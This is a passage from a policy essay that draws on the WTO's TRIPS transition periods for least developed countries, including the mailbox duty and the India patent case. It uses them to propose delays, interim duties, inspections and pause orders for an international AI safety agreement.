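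Article 65 has no procedure for extending a developing country's delay, so a government that wanted longer would have needed a special waiver of WTO rules. But for LDCs, Article 66.1 provides that the Council for TRIPS, on which all members sit, "shall, upon duly motivated request by a least-developed country Member, accord extensions". The article does not limit the length or number of extensions or require the country to show progress. In July 1990, negotiators had considered a stricter version, under which a committee "may" grant LDCs extra time but could not renew it.

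The word "shall" gave LDCs a right to more time but left the length of the extension open. Saez (2013), in *LDCs Obtain New Waiver On IP Obligations At WTO*, quotes a WTO source who said "there was never any doubt" that members would grant the 2013 extension. Members argued only about the terms. The wording is probably only part of the explanation, because LDC markets were also too small for rich members to fight over, unlike India's drug industry.

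### What LDCs asked for and what they got

In October 2005, ten weeks before the first deadline, Zambia asked for another 15 years on behalf of the LDCs. The United States offered five years and then six, according to Gerhardsen (2005), in *LDCs Agree To Shorter Extension For TRIPS Implementation*. The two sides settled on seven and a half, which Rwanda called a "painful compromise". Zambia said the group would have preferred about ten, according to Our World Is Not for Sale's *TRIPS transition period for LDCs extended 7.5 years with conditions*. The LDCs also had to accept a standstill clause, a promise not to weaken the protection they already gave.

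Some rich members, particularly the United States, had wanted each country to apply separately. But a ministerial conference in Hong Kong was two weeks away, so they agreed to a single date for all LDCs. Hold and Mercurio conclude that the length was simply the result of haggling. Nobody appears to have worked out how long an LDC would need to write the laws and train the officials.

Before the next deadline, LDC diplomats informally discussed a further delay of 15 years. In November 2012 Haiti went further and asked, on the LDCs' behalf, for each country's delay to last as long as it remained an LDC. The European Union complained that this gave no clear idea of where the LDCs were heading, and Switzerland objected to an exemption with no end date. The LDCs accepted a fixed delay of eight years and in return avoided a binding standstill clause. India, Brazil and China welcomed the result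 but complained that a small group had negotiated it without them.

The LDCs made the same open-ended request for medicines in 2015 and got 17 years. The American ambassador and the envoys of Bangladesh and Uganda reached an informal deal on 29 October, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *LDC Pharma IP Waiver Until 2033 Approved By WTO TRIPS Council* (2015), and the Council adopted it eight days later. UNAIDS welcomed the decision in *Extended TRIPS transition period for pharmaceutical products* (2015). Rich governments may have agreed to a longer period for medicines because few wanted to be seen opposing cheap medicines for the poorest countries.

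In October 2020 Chad went further and asked for a general delay that would last as long as a country was an LDC and for twelve years afterwards. According to IISD, a sustainable development think tank, the wider membership approved neither part, and the LDCs got 13 years, with no extra time for countries that had left the category. Bangladesh's ambassador, Md Mustafizur Rahman, said that the United States and the European Union had been reluctant to agree even to that. In The Business Standard's *TRIPS transition for LDCs extended by 13 years*, he explained that the LDCs had wanted a long period so that they would not have to negotiate so often.

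The ten-year delay has therefore grown to thirty-eight and a half years, a length nobody proposed. Rich members have refused every request for an open-ended exemption but have granted a new fixed period each time the old one ran out. For a country that stays on the LDC list, the result so far has been much the same as an open-ended exemption.

### Whether more time helped

Hold and Mercurio judged in 2013 that an extension alone would achieve nothing. After more than seventeen years, most LDCs had not made substantial progress or treated the subject as a priority. They thought that an unconditional extension only postpones compliance, and that repeated extensions make people doubt that the LDCs will ever have to comply.

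Hold and Mercurio suggest that WTO members could instead have let the deadline pass and promised not to bring cases against LDCs for a set period. The LDCs would then have been openly in breach, which Hold and Mercurio think would have been more honest and would have kept pressure on everyone to act. The LDCs would also have lost little, because a case was unlikely anyway. No government had much to gain from suing a country with such a small market, and doing so would have looked terrible. Hold and Mercurio admit that such a promise would not by itself have produced compliance either.

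The LDCs and their supporters reply that the delay was always meant to help countries develop technology, not to help them comply. Article 66.1 grants it because of the countries' need for "flexibility to create a viable technological base". Manufacturers often learn by copying, which patents restrict, so ending the delay before the base exists would defeat its purpose. The South Centre (2021), a research organisation set up by developing countries, called the request for a delay until graduation "very sound", because the obstacles to building a technological base last as long as the conditions that put a country on the list. In 2005, an LDC official argued that the countries still needed time because rich members had not transferred the technology they promised.

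The reply is a fair reading of the agreement, but it makes the delay very hard to end, because nobody has defined a viable technological base or measured how close each country is to having one. Bangladesh built a substantial drug industry while it was exempt from medicine patents, but most other LDCs did not, which suggests that freedom to copy helps only countries that already have some factories, engineers and customers.

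The argument is weaker for the AI duties that can safely wait. A government that has to train evaluators or register small clusters can still let its companies build and sell ordinary AI products, so these duties do not block learning as a drug patent does. Training limits do block it for a state that wants to build frontier models, but postponing them is too dangerous. A delay in an AI agreement therefore mainly gives a government time to prepare an institution, and the parties can check whether it is doing so. If it is not, Hold and Mercurio's objection applies fully.

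### How much AI changes during a delay

Patent law changed little between 2005 and 2013, but AI will change substantially over a delay of that length. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate for Epoch AI that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for *t* years, the computing power sold each quarter would grow by a factor of 2.5^*t*. The table applies this formula to several lengths of delay, including some from TRIPS, and adds a slower growth rate for comparison.

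| Length of delay | Growth at 2.5-fold a year | Growth at 2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 years | 6.3 | 4 |
| 4 years (developing countries' extra time under TRIPS) | 39 | 16 |
| 7.5 years (LDC extension of 2005) | 965 | 181 |
| 10 years (original LDC delay) | 9,500 | 1,000 |
| 13 years (LDC extension of 2021) | 149,000 | 8,200 |

These figures extrapolate a trend less than three years old and are not forecasts. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that it is still slowing, although the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Money and electricity would probably run short long before sales had grown 9,500-fold. This uncertainty is a reason to avoid long delays, because negotiators who grant a ten-year delay cannot know what they are exempting. The two columns differ by a factor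 of about 1.6 after two years and by a factor of nine after ten.

A country that has the equivalent of 100 H100 chips when the agreement starts, and whose stock grows 2.5-fold a year, would have about 3,900 after four years. On the assumptions used earlier for H100s, the original chips would take about three years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, and the larger stock could finish it in a month. If the computation needed for the same result also kept falling by two-thirds a year, the larger stock could achieve that result in about nine hours.

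Few lagging states will follow such a smooth curve. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. A typical lagging state will probably have very few chips for years, until a foreign company builds one large data centre there. Such a centre can grow quickly. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns, grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 200,000 in less than six months.

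### Fixed dates and events

A finance ministry can budget for a fixed date, a parliament can schedule a law around it, and nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But the date is not tied to the risk. A four-year delay may be needlessly strict for a country that still has hardly any chips in the fifth year, and it is far too long for one where a large data centre opens in the second.

The alternative is to end the delay when a specified event occurs, such as the approval of the country's first large data centre. This tracks the risk much more closely, but it gives a government little reason to prepare. Officials who expect no data centre will not set up a licensing authority, and they may have only months to do so once an investor arrives. The specified event must also include expansions, or a company could open a small centre and double it twice without ending the delay. The LDCs' requests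 of 2012, 2015 and 2020 also tied the end of the delay to an event, and rich members rejected them partly because the event might never happen.

A second kind of event could happen outside the country. The parties might agree that some delays end everywhere once any developer's model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. An unsupervised copy of such a model would be a greater danger in every country. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a rough idea of how long governments would have to react. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, which anybody can download, was about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. A notice period of more than half a year could therefore be too long, at least for cyber abilities.

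However, capability thresholds are harder to use than building permits. Evaluators can disagree about a test result, and a developer that dislikes the consequences can choose an easy test. A lagging state would also find it unfair to lose its delay because a company in California trained a model that crossed the threshold. This trigger is best kept for a few duties, above all the security of model weights, in states still allowed to rely on lighter checks. States that lose time this way should get extra help at once.

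The parties can also combine a date with an event and end the delay at whichever comes first. WTO members have done this since 2005. Their latest decision, the Council for TRIPS's *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1* (2021), runs until July 2034 or until a country stops being a least developed country, "whichever date is earlier". The event in the TRIPS version is a weak trigger because the UN can postpone a country's exit from the list, as it did for Bangladesh. Building permits and large chip orders are better triggers because inspectors can verify them.

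For AI, the best choice is to end the delay on a fixed date or when a specified event occurs, whichever comes first. The date gives a government a reason to start preparing, and the event protects everyone else if a data centre arrives before then. The drawback is that a state could lose several years of promised time while it is still setting up its authority. It would then need outside evaluators and licensing officers immediately, so the parties should arrange for them before the delay begins.

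The date should be fairly close. Two years may be enough for finding small clusters, and four for a licensing or testing body, if help arrives on time. Short periods have a drawback, as the LDCs understood well. Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group that Saez quotes, warned in 2013 that eight years would leave countries unsure whether any new law they tried could last. A technical body could reduce the need for negotiations by adjusting the thresholds each year under an agreed formula while the date stayed the same.

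### Who decides on an extension

Some governments will still miss the date for good reasons, such as a war or a donor that never paid. The agreement should allow extensions but make them discretionary, replacing the "shall" of Article 66.1 with "may". Each state would apply individually and name the duty it could not yet carry out. This is close to what the United States wanted from the LDCs in 2005, and it would disadvantage weak states, because a government applying alone is easier to pressure. The LDCs did better in 2013, when they were more organised and supported one another. Published criteria would give a government applying alone some protection.

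A technical body should first establish how many chips the country has, whether anyone has approved a large data centre there, and what the government has done with the time and help it received. The parties could then vote on whether to extend the delay. Under a consensus rule like the WTO's, a single party could block an extension because of an unrelated dispute. Under a simple majority rule, lagging states could extend one another's delays indefinitely, since they would probably outnumber the rest. The agreement could instead require two majorities, one among the states that host frontier developers or large data centres and one among all the others. Each extension might last a year at most, and the delay would still end early if the country got a large data centre.

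The decision on an extension also needs a deadline. WTO members granted the general extensions 33, 20 and 2 days before the old period expired. Asking early did not help much in 2020. The request came nine months before expiry, but discussions on the text began late, according to the South Centre. Governments cannot plan a budget or a law on two days' notice. An AI agreement could require a request a year before the delay ends and a decision six months before it ends.

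If the parties cannot agree by then, the delay should end on schedule, because continuing it until they agree would reward whichever side stalled. TRIPS had the same rule, but it worked poorly as a threat. Most LDCs would have been in breach in July 2013, as Hold and Mercurio point out, but everyone knew that nobody would bring a case against them.

A delay's end date is more credible if the state can cope when the delay ends. For licensing and model testing, each party could agree when it joins that an outside body will do the work if its own authority is not ready in time. The outside body would need no further consent, and a government that dislikes having foreigners approve projects on its territory would have a good reason to finish setting up its own authority. For rules on deployed products and the collection of minor incident reports, the parties can let the delay run for another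 year while they argue.

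## Writing and enforcing interim duties

During a transition period, a government could repeal the few safety rules it has, or let companies finish projects that its future regulator would have refused. Drafters can guard against this with interim duties, smaller duties that apply until the delayed one takes effect. The two main interim duties in TRIPS were the standstill clause and the "mailbox". The mailbox required countries without medicine patents to accept applications for them years before having to decide on them. It led to the first TRIPS case to reach a WTO panel, and the United States largely won that case against India.

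### The standstill clause

Article 65.5 of TRIPS barred members using a delay under Article 65, mainly developing countries, from changing their laws, regulations or practice during the delay in ways that made them less consistent with the agreement. For example, TRIPS requires patents to last 20 years. A country with 15-year patents could keep that term until its delay ended but could not cut it to ten years. Article 66.1, which gave least developed countries their longer delay, had no such condition.

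Rich members obtained a nearly identical no-rollback clause when they extended the LDCs' delay in 2005. The LDCs left it out of their next request, in 2012, and the United States and the European Union asked to restore it. Infojustice (2013), a website on intellectual property and the public interest, reported the LDCs' arguments. Their diplomats pointed to the preamble of TRIPS, in which members recognise that LDCs need "maximum flexibility" in applying the rules at home. One diplomat said that the clause would amount to amending Article 66.1 without using the WTO's amendment procedure. The LDCs also argued that rich countries had adjusted their own laws freely before TRIPS existed. The LDCs said they had no plan to scrap their laws and only wanted to keep the freedom to change them.

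The case for the clause is that other members grant a delay so that a country can move towards the rules. A country that moves away from them will have more to do at the deadline and a stronger reason to ask for another extension. Companies that invested under the old law also lose protection they relied on. In a policy brief that Infojustice summarised, Abbott wrote instead that the LDCs' main concern was their technology and that adopting TRIPS rules was "not the end in itself".

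The clause also treated early movers worse than others. OAPI, an African organisation, had adopted TRIPS standards early, and after 2005 its LDC members could not return to weaker rules, at least outside medicines. An LDC that had never granted patents could continue not to grant them. A government that expects a standstill clause therefore has a reason not to try out new rules early.

In 2013 the two sides settled on a statement in which the LDCs expressed their "determination" to preserve and continue their progress. The same decision confirmed that the LDCs could make full use of the TRIPS flexibilities. A panel could hardly find a government in breach of a statement of determination, so in practice the LDCs had won the argument.

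### The mailbox

A patent office grants a patent only if the invention was new on the day the inventor applied. A drug that a company had described in public in 1996 would no longer be new in 2005. If developing countries had ignored medicine patents for ten years, the drugs invented in that time could never have been patented there.

Article 70.8 prevented this. From 1 January 1995, a member that did not yet grant patents on medicines and farm chemicals had to accept applications for them and record the filing date. When its transition period ended, it had to assess each invention as of its filing date and protect the successful ones for the rest of the 20-year patent term, which ran from that date. A company that applied in 1996 and received its patent in 2006 would have ten years of protection left.

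Article 70.9 protected some companies while their applications waited in the mailbox. If a company had since obtained a patent and marketing approval for the product in another member, a delaying country that also approved the product for sale had to give the company exclusive marketing rights. These lasted five years, or until the country granted or rejected the patent if that came sooner. Local manufacturers could therefore lose the right to copy a drug well before 2005. The United States described the exclusive marketing rights as what developing countries gave in return for their longer delay on product patents.

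The duties to store patent applications in a "mailbox" and to grant marketing rights applied regardless of any transition period. WTO members later exempted least developed countries, waiving the marketing-rights duty for medicines in 2002 and the mailbox duty in 2015, so Bangladesh was free to discard its stored applications in 2022.

### The case against India

India's Patents Act of 1970 allowed patents on methods of making medicines but not on the medicines themselves. Parliament was not sitting when the mailbox duty was about to begin, so on 31 December 1994 the president issued an ordinance that created a mailbox and a system of marketing rights. The ordinance expired on 26 March 1995, because India's constitution ends such ordinances six weeks after Parliament reassembles. Companies had filed 125 applications by then, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *India*.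 The government introduced a bill to make the system permanent, and the lower house passed it. The upper house sent the bill to a committee, where it remained until it lapsed with Parliament's dissolution in May 1996.

The government maintained that it had kept the mailbox running by other means. It said that in April 1995 it had instructed the patent offices to keep accepting applications, store them separately and send none to an examiner before 2005. It did not publish these instructions. According to the final ruling, *India* (1997), by the WTO's court of appeal, the Appellate Body, it did not show the text to the judges at either stage of the case.

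The patent offices did accept applications. By October 1997 they had received 1,924, including 531 from American applicants, and had rejected none. They had also published details of the applications in the official gazette. India argued that this was a working mailbox and that TRIPS left it free to choose how to run one.

The United States, which asked for a panel in November 1996, replied that the instructions contradicted the Patents Act. The Act required the patent office to send every complete application to an examiner and to refuse any for an unpatentable substance. A rival manufacturer could therefore ask an Indian court to enforce the Act, and the applicant might lose both the application and its filing date. The panel accepted this argument in September 1997.

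The Appellate Body upheld the result in December but narrowed the reasoning. It rejected the panel's views that India had to remove any reasonable doubt that it would honour the applications later, and that judges must always take account of what members and companies legitimately expect. India owed applicants only "a sound legal basis" for preserving their dates, and could choose how to provide it. But the appeal judges were not persuaded that the instructions would survive a challenge in an Indian court. The government had first tried an ordinance and then a bill, which implied that it had thought legislation necessary, and an expert group had advised it that the mailbox needed a formal legal basis.

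The issue of marketing rights was simpler, because India admitted that nobody in its government had the legal power to grant them. India argued that it would need this power only when a company qualified, but the Appellate Body held that the power should have existed since January 1995. The panel had also found that at least one American company had already met the conditions and had not applied because it could not find out how.

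The United States lost on one point, its claim that India had failed to publish its system. It raised this claim during the hearings but had not listed it when it asked for the panel. It explained that India had not mentioned the instructions during the earlier consultations. The Appellate Body still rejected the claim, but it told governments to disclose the facts from the start of a dispute.

India then lost a nearly identical case brought by the European Communities. It withdrew its appeal in September 1998 and promised to change the law before 19 April 1999, according to GRAIN's *India to accept WTO patent ruling* (1998). Parliament enacted the change on 26 March 1999, exactly four years after the ordinance lapsed. WIPO's *The Patents (Amendment) Act, 1999* (1999) shows that the change took effect retroactively from 1 January 1995.

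Backdating repaired most of the damage because the patent offices had kept the applications and their dates. A company that had missed out on marketing rights could not recover those years, but its loss was financial and confined to one country.

### Why nobody sues an LDC

India was worth suing because it had a large market and a drug industry that foreign companies feared. No member appears ever to have brought a WTO case against a least developed country (LDC). *Least Developed Countries in the WTO Dispute Settlement System* (Tania, 2015) found that LDCs made up a fifth of the membership but accounted for less than one per cent of participation in disputes. By 2012 only one LDC, Bangladesh, had brought a complaint, according to the Asian Development Bank's *WTO dispute settlement* (2012).

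Hold and Mercurio's explanation, that a case would gain the complainant little and look terrible, is probably the main one. The WTO's dispute rules also ask members to exercise due restraint before bringing a case against an LDC. A powerful government also has easier methods, such as putting a country on a watch list. South Centre (2026) notes that members have settled most disagreements about TRIPS in consultations, without formal proceedings. It adds that merely starting a case puts pressure on a government with few lawyers.

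From 2005 to 2013, the LDCs were under a standstill clause that nobody was likely to enforce. The LDCs never sued rich members over the technology transfer those members had promised. The TRIPS record therefore does not show whether legal proceedings can make a very poor country keep an interim duty. The India case is good evidence only for a large country that depends on exports and accepts the court.

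### How a losing country can block a ruling

That last condition no longer holds. WTO members adopt a panel's report within 60 days, which makes it binding, unless they all agree to reject it or one side appeals. Under the procedure printed in WTO panel reports, members cannot adopt an appealed report until the appeal is over. The Appellate Body has no members left and has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States will not agree to fill its vacancies. A country that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

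On 24 November 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start choosing new Appellate Body judges, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again. It says the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. If India's case arose today, the government could appeal the panel's report and leave its mailbox unchanged.

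Some members have partly worked around the problem. One group has agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. A European Union regulation lets the EU retaliate against a country that blocks a ruling by appealing, and the EU is considering using it against Indonesia over nickel exports, according to Gopakumar's *The looming spectre of 'non-violation complaints'*. Arbitration works only between members that agree to it, and retaliation works only for a party strong enough to carry it out.

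An AI agreement would need a safeguard against the same tactic. If appointing inspectors or judges requires every party's consent, any party that expects to lose a case can block the appointments. The agreement could keep current inspectors and judges in office until the parties replace them, and let the UN Secretary-General fill any seat left empty for 60 days.

### Complaints that allege no breach

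WTO law also lets a member complain about a measure that breaks no rule. The idea comes from tariff bargaining. A country might promise to cut its tariff on imported fertiliser and then subsidise its own producers so heavily that foreign exporters sell no more than before. The exporters' government can claim it has lost a benefit it reasonably expected, and the usual remedy is compensation. Such complaints are rare. By the time of the India ruling, panels had upheld four of the 14 brought in almost half a century.

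The TRIPS negotiators could not agree whether no-breach complaints made sense for patents, so Article 64 barred them for five years and required members to study the matter. Each ministerial conference from 2001 renewed the ban until the one in Yaoundé, Cameroon, which ended on 30 March 2026 without doing so. The IPKat's *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired* (2026) describes how the question became tied to a separate dispute over customs duties on electronic commerce and never got ministers' full attention.

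The United States and Switzerland hold that members can now bring such complaints, because TRIPS adopts the WTO's general dispute rules and only the temporary ban kept the rules on these complaints from applying. Most other members, including the European Union, Japan, Canada and developing countries, have argued that members must first agree by consensus on the scope of such complaints. South Centre supports the majority. The India ruling also supports it to some extent, because the Appellate Body left the question to the TRIPS Council and denied that judges could settle it through interpretation. But it did so while the original ban was still in force.

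Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, cites unnamed participants who said that Brazil, China and the LDCs were among those who backed the majority view at a Council meeting in April. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the WTO's General Council ended a two-day meeting in October without concrete decisions on this or any other issue.

Gopakumar fears that any country issuing a compulsory licence will now invite a complaint. *The TRIPS NVC Moratorium Lapsed. That’s the Real Story* (2026) extends the worry to the copyright exceptions that AI companies rely on when they train models. In the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026), one contributor doubts that many cases will follow. That seems right, partly because a losing country could block the ruling with an appeal.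 The threat of a complaint may still deter a health ministry that cannot afford the lawyers.

Drafters of an AI agreement would face a harder choice about such complaints. Any list of interim duties will have gaps. A government could register every chip and admit every inspector while offering cheap electricity to developers that had failed to get a licence elsewhere and now worked just below the agreement's threshold. Other parties would want some way to object. But if they could punish a state that had kept every written duty, powerful parties could use complaints to withdraw the extra time they had granted.

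The agreement could send these complaints to its technical body instead of a court. The body could propose a new interim duty for every state in the same position, subject to a quick vote, but nobody could penalise the state for what it had done before the vote.

### Interim duties for AI

The TRIPS standstill clause restricts changes in the law, so copying it word for word into an AI agreement would do little. Many lagging states have hardly any AI law to weaken, and such a state could go from no advanced chips to 50,000 without changing any regulations. An AI standstill clause therefore has to restrict activity as well as legal changes.

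It should also let governments experiment, as the LDCs wanted. A state should be free to repeal its rules on products such as hiring software, but not rules that protect people abroad, such as security requirements for model weights.

The following interim duties would apply from the first day of a transition period. Most are those parts of the larger duties that cannot safely be postponed.

| Interim duty | What it requires | Evidence of a breach |
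|---|---|---|
| Standstill | No weakening of rules that protect other countries; no growth in computing power beyond the exempt level without notice | A repealed law; an unannounced building site or chip order |
| Register of large clusters | Operators declare their chips, the owners and the location | Exporters' sales records that exceed the register; unexplained electricity use |
| Register of training runs | Developers declare the customer, place and planned number of operations before they start | Computer logs of a long, large run that nobody declared; a new model with no entry |
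| Incident reports | The government passes serious incidents to other parties within days | A developer's internal records; a whistleblower's account; another country's report of the same event |
| Outside inspection | Inspectors can enter declared and suspected sites at short notice | A refused visit; deleted logs; empty racks where the register lists chips |
| No new covered activity | The state issues no licences until its regulator exists; until then, only a recognised outside body can approve a covered run | A covered run without that approval; a licence from a ministry |

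Evidence of compliance is strongest for chips, because the exporter and the importer each keep records and an inspector can count the chips on site. It is weakest for incident reporting, because a country that reports no incidents for two years may have had none or may be hiding them. Inspectors would need access to developers' own records before anyone could call this a breach.

The last duty in the table is the most burdensome, because a government that hopes to attract a frontier developer would have to send every application abroad. The outside body should have to answer within a fixed time and give reasons, since its delays could otherwise amount to a ban on all covered training in the country.

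The agreement also needs a cut-off date for what counts as "new" activity. If the cut-off were the day the agreement took effect, companies would hurry to start projects while governments were still ratifying it. The cut-off should be the day negotiators publish the final text.

The technical body will lower the thresholds over time, so a training run that is exempt in the first year may be covered by the third. If developers also had to declare runs somewhat below the threshold in the register of training runs, the new regulator could later apply the rules then in force to the resulting models.

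An Indian patent examiner in 2005 could still give an inventor who applied in 1996 most of the protection they were owed, but a regulator cannot recall a model whose weights have been on the internet for two years. Developers should therefore keep the weights of these registered models private until the regulator or the outside body has reviewed them. This would delay some open releases that turn out to be harmless, though a fast outside review would shorten the delay.

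### What the India case implies for drafting

A ministry circular may not be enough to make data centre operators admit foreign inspectors. If the country's statutes protect trade secrets and private property, an operator could ask a court to keep the inspectors out and might well win, even if the ministry issued the circular in good faith. India's patent instructions had the same weakness. A government should therefore give the interim duties the force of law before its delay begins, and deposit the text with the agreement's secretariat.

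Some parliaments will need longer than that, and a temporary decree may be the best a government can do. India told the TRIPS Council about its ordinance but, by the time of the ruling, had not told it that the ordinance had expired. An AI agreement could attach a consequence to the expiry date, such as pausing deliveries of advanced chips until a permanent law is in place. Exporters could also write a right of inspection into each sales contract. This would bind the operator while parliament debated, but the government could still refuse inspectors a visa.

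India's patent offices, however, did in practice much of what TRIPS required. In AI, a state with an excellent statute but nobody to carry it out would be more dangerous. Parties should therefore judge compliance by inspections as well as by legal texts.

The failed American claim also suggests that inspectors who find an unlicensed training run while looking for unregistered chips should be able to act on it without starting a new case. The government should also have to explain discrepancies. If exporters report 5,000 chips and the register lists 3,000, the complaining party should not have to prove anything more, and the government should have perhaps two weeks to account for the other 2,000.

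### Stopping the run before judging the case

Almost 29 months passed between the American request for a panel and India's change of law. On the assumptions used earlier, 1,000 H100 chips need under four months for a training run of 10^25 operations, so they could complete seven consecutive runs in that time. A ruling after that delay could punish the government or change its law, but it could not get rid of the models.

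The technical body should therefore be able to order an operator to pause a suspicious run within hours, before anyone has proved a breach. The pause would end after a week unless a small panel of experts confirmed it, and a full hearing could follow at normal speed. If the suspicion proved wrong, the developer would receive compensation from a common fund.

If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, mistakenly pausing a 50,000-chip run for a week costs $21 million. With the invented figures used earlier, one unlicensed run carries an expected harm of 0.001 × $2 trillion, or $2 billion. If a pause prevented that harm, pausing would be worth the cost even if only slightly more than 1% of suspicions were correct. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times lower would want much better evidence before pausing a run.

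Governments could abuse the power to order a pause by using it to slow down a competitor, so the power should belong to the technical body's staff and not to any one party. The staff should have to publish their reasons once the pause ends. A company that suffered repeated false alarms would then at least have a record to support a complaint.

The agreement also has to settle who may raise a suspected breach. Only governments can bring WTO cases. In AI, the developer's own government may have the best information and may prefer to say nothing, so the technical body should be able to open a case itself. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, the secretariat can raise a suspected breach and a country can report its own. A government that reports losing track of a small cluster needs help finding it, and penalizing it would discourage other governments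 from reporting.

A pause order depends on the operator or the host government to carry it out. The operator may obey because it needs spare parts and more chips, and the host government can cut off the electricity. If both refuse, the other parties can only apply economic pressure, which may take months to work. This is a strong reason to have inspectors in place before the chips arrive.

Ordinary proceedings are good enough for disputes over product rules or incomplete reports of minor incidents, where waiting a year for a ruling does limited harm.

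## Building the capacity to comply

A transition period gives a poor state time, but may not give it the money, trained people and equipment that its national authority also needs. Rich members made two promises to help with this in Articles 66.2 and 67 of TRIPS.

### What rich members promised

Article 66.2 of the TRIPS Agreement obliges rich members to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to least-developed countries (LDCs), to help them build "a sound and viable technological base". Watal and Caminero (2018), in *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement*, point out that governments only have to offer incentives with that aim, and don't have to transfer any technology or make sure that anyone else does. TRIPS does not define "incentives" or "technology transfer", and it sets no required amount. JURIST's *Article 66.2 of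 TRIPS Agreement* (2021) describes the article as binding but hard to enforce, because its wording is broad and the technology is usually privately owned.

Article 67 of the TRIPS Agreement requires rich members to provide technical and financial cooperation to developing countries and LDCs, on request and on terms that both sides accept. This includes help with drafting laws, setting up patent offices and training their staff. Hold and Mercurio find it unclear whether a donor meets this duty by spending some money or only once the recipient can comply. The second reading would make donors partly responsible for how well institutions such as patent offices work in other countries.

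### Counting incentives

For several years nobody checked what rich members were doing about Article 66.2. Bangladesh mentioned it in passing at a 1997 TRIPS Council meeting. It became a separate agenda item in December 1998, apparently in exchange for a review of the mailbox, and Haiti then asked how members were carrying it out. Regular reports began only in 2003.

Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, read all 830 pages of reports that rich WTO members had filed from 1999 to 2007, which described 292 programmes. Moon checked whether each programme was aimed at LDCs that belonged to the WTO, and whether it passed on technical skills, knowledge or equipment. Moon defined technology transfer broadly, counting scholarships in technical subjects, insurance for investors and sending skilled volunteers. Only 90 programmes were aimed specifically at LDC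 members, and 64 of those, or 22 per cent of all 292, involved technology transfer.

Much of the rest was ordinary foreign aid. Australia listed about $300 million for governance programmes without identifying any technology in them, and Ireland submitted a report stating that it was not involved in technology transfer. Only Sweden said that a programme existed because of Article 66.2. Moon counted programmes and could not measure how much technology reached LDCs, which may have gained something from programmes open to all developing countries. But governments were describing their own record, so the reports probably overstate what they did.

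Later evidence is similar. Moon (2011) updated the analysis in *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* and found little sign of significant incentives beyond what donors would have offered anyway. In its *Proposal on the Implementation of Article 66.2* (2018), the LDC Group complained that many reports still named recipients that were not LDCs. It asked members to consider new incentives, such as technology-transfer conditions in government contracts for work in LDCs.

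The WTO (2023) counted more than 350 reports since TRIPS began, and those for 2018 to 2020 alone listed over 754 programmes. But in 2021, 26 years after the promise took effect, the WTO's staff drew up a questionnaire asking LDCs which technologies they needed, and 18 countries answered. If donors to an AI agreement had to report only their "support for safety capacity", the result could be much the same. They should instead report how many inspectors they have trained, for which country, and whether those inspectors still work there.

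### The needs assessments

In 2005, when WTO members extended the LDCs' deadline for complying with TRIPS, they also asked each LDC to state, preferably by January 2008, what help it needed. Rich members were to respond with assistance under Article 67. By July 2013, only eight of the 34 LDC members had submitted an assessment.

Uganda and Sierra Leone were the first to submit assessments, in October 2007. Britain's development ministry paid for most of the work, and a research centre in Geneva and a consulting firm helped carry it out. Uganda followed up with a programme that described each activity and set a timetable and a budget of about $2 million. Bangladesh did its assessment without a donor and submitted it in March 2010. The document was 20 pages long, with a single page of rough figures for the roughly $71 million Bangladesh requested. Rwanda and Tanzania submitted their assessments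 later that year, Senegal in 2011, Mali in 2012 and Madagascar in February 2013.

The two budgets differ so much partly because nobody had said what an assessment should contain. Bangladesh's total included $14.5 million for community museums and research on traditional knowledge. That spending makes some sense if the purpose is an intellectual property system that helps the country develop, but some donors would pay only for compliance with TRIPS.

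Neither approach worked. According to Hold and Mercurio, the eight countries received little response and too little money to make substantial progress. The WTO's staff arranged meetings between LDCs and donors, held workshops and helped organise two symposia, where participants mostly agreed that better coordination was needed.

Rich members and LDCs each had reasons to wait for the other. Rich members praised the eight assessments and invited the remaining LDCs to submit theirs. But those LDCs could see how little the eight countries that had submitted one had received, and an assessment would take up officials they could hardly spare. They also lost nothing by waiting, since the 2013 extension covered every LDC whether or not it had submitted an assessment.

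The donors were waiting for projects they could fund. Aid agencies usually want measurable results and a say in the design. Many of the plans did not offer these, so a donor would have had to start again with its own study. Some governments had no budget for this kind of aid, and many people in aid agencies doubted that stronger patents would help poor countries. Donors could not agree on who should coordinate the work, and several opposed giving the job to the WTO because it is not a development organisation.

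Rich members also cared more about compliance in countries like Brazil and India, where, as Hold and Mercurio note, their companies had more at stake. If that was the main problem, a better form would have changed little. Donors should care more about compliance with an AI agreement, because an unsupervised data centre in a poor country could endanger their own citizens. They may still lose interest in countries that have no data centre yet, even though those are the countries with time to prepare.

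### Letting each country sort its own duties

WTO members tried another method in the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in February 2017 and is meant to speed up customs procedures. Each developing country and LDC sorts the agreement's duties into three categories. It applies Category A duties at the start, or after one year if it is an LDC, and Category B duties from a later date that it chooses. Category C duties are those it can meet only with more time and outside help, and it does not have to apply them while it still lacks the capacity.

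Countries have responded much better than they did to the TRIPS needs assessments. The WTO's *Notification of indicative and definitive dates for implementation* shows that all 32 LDCs with Category B duties have supplied all their dates. Dates are easier to supply than costed plans, but countries also benefited immediately from supplying them, because each got the timetable it had chosen.

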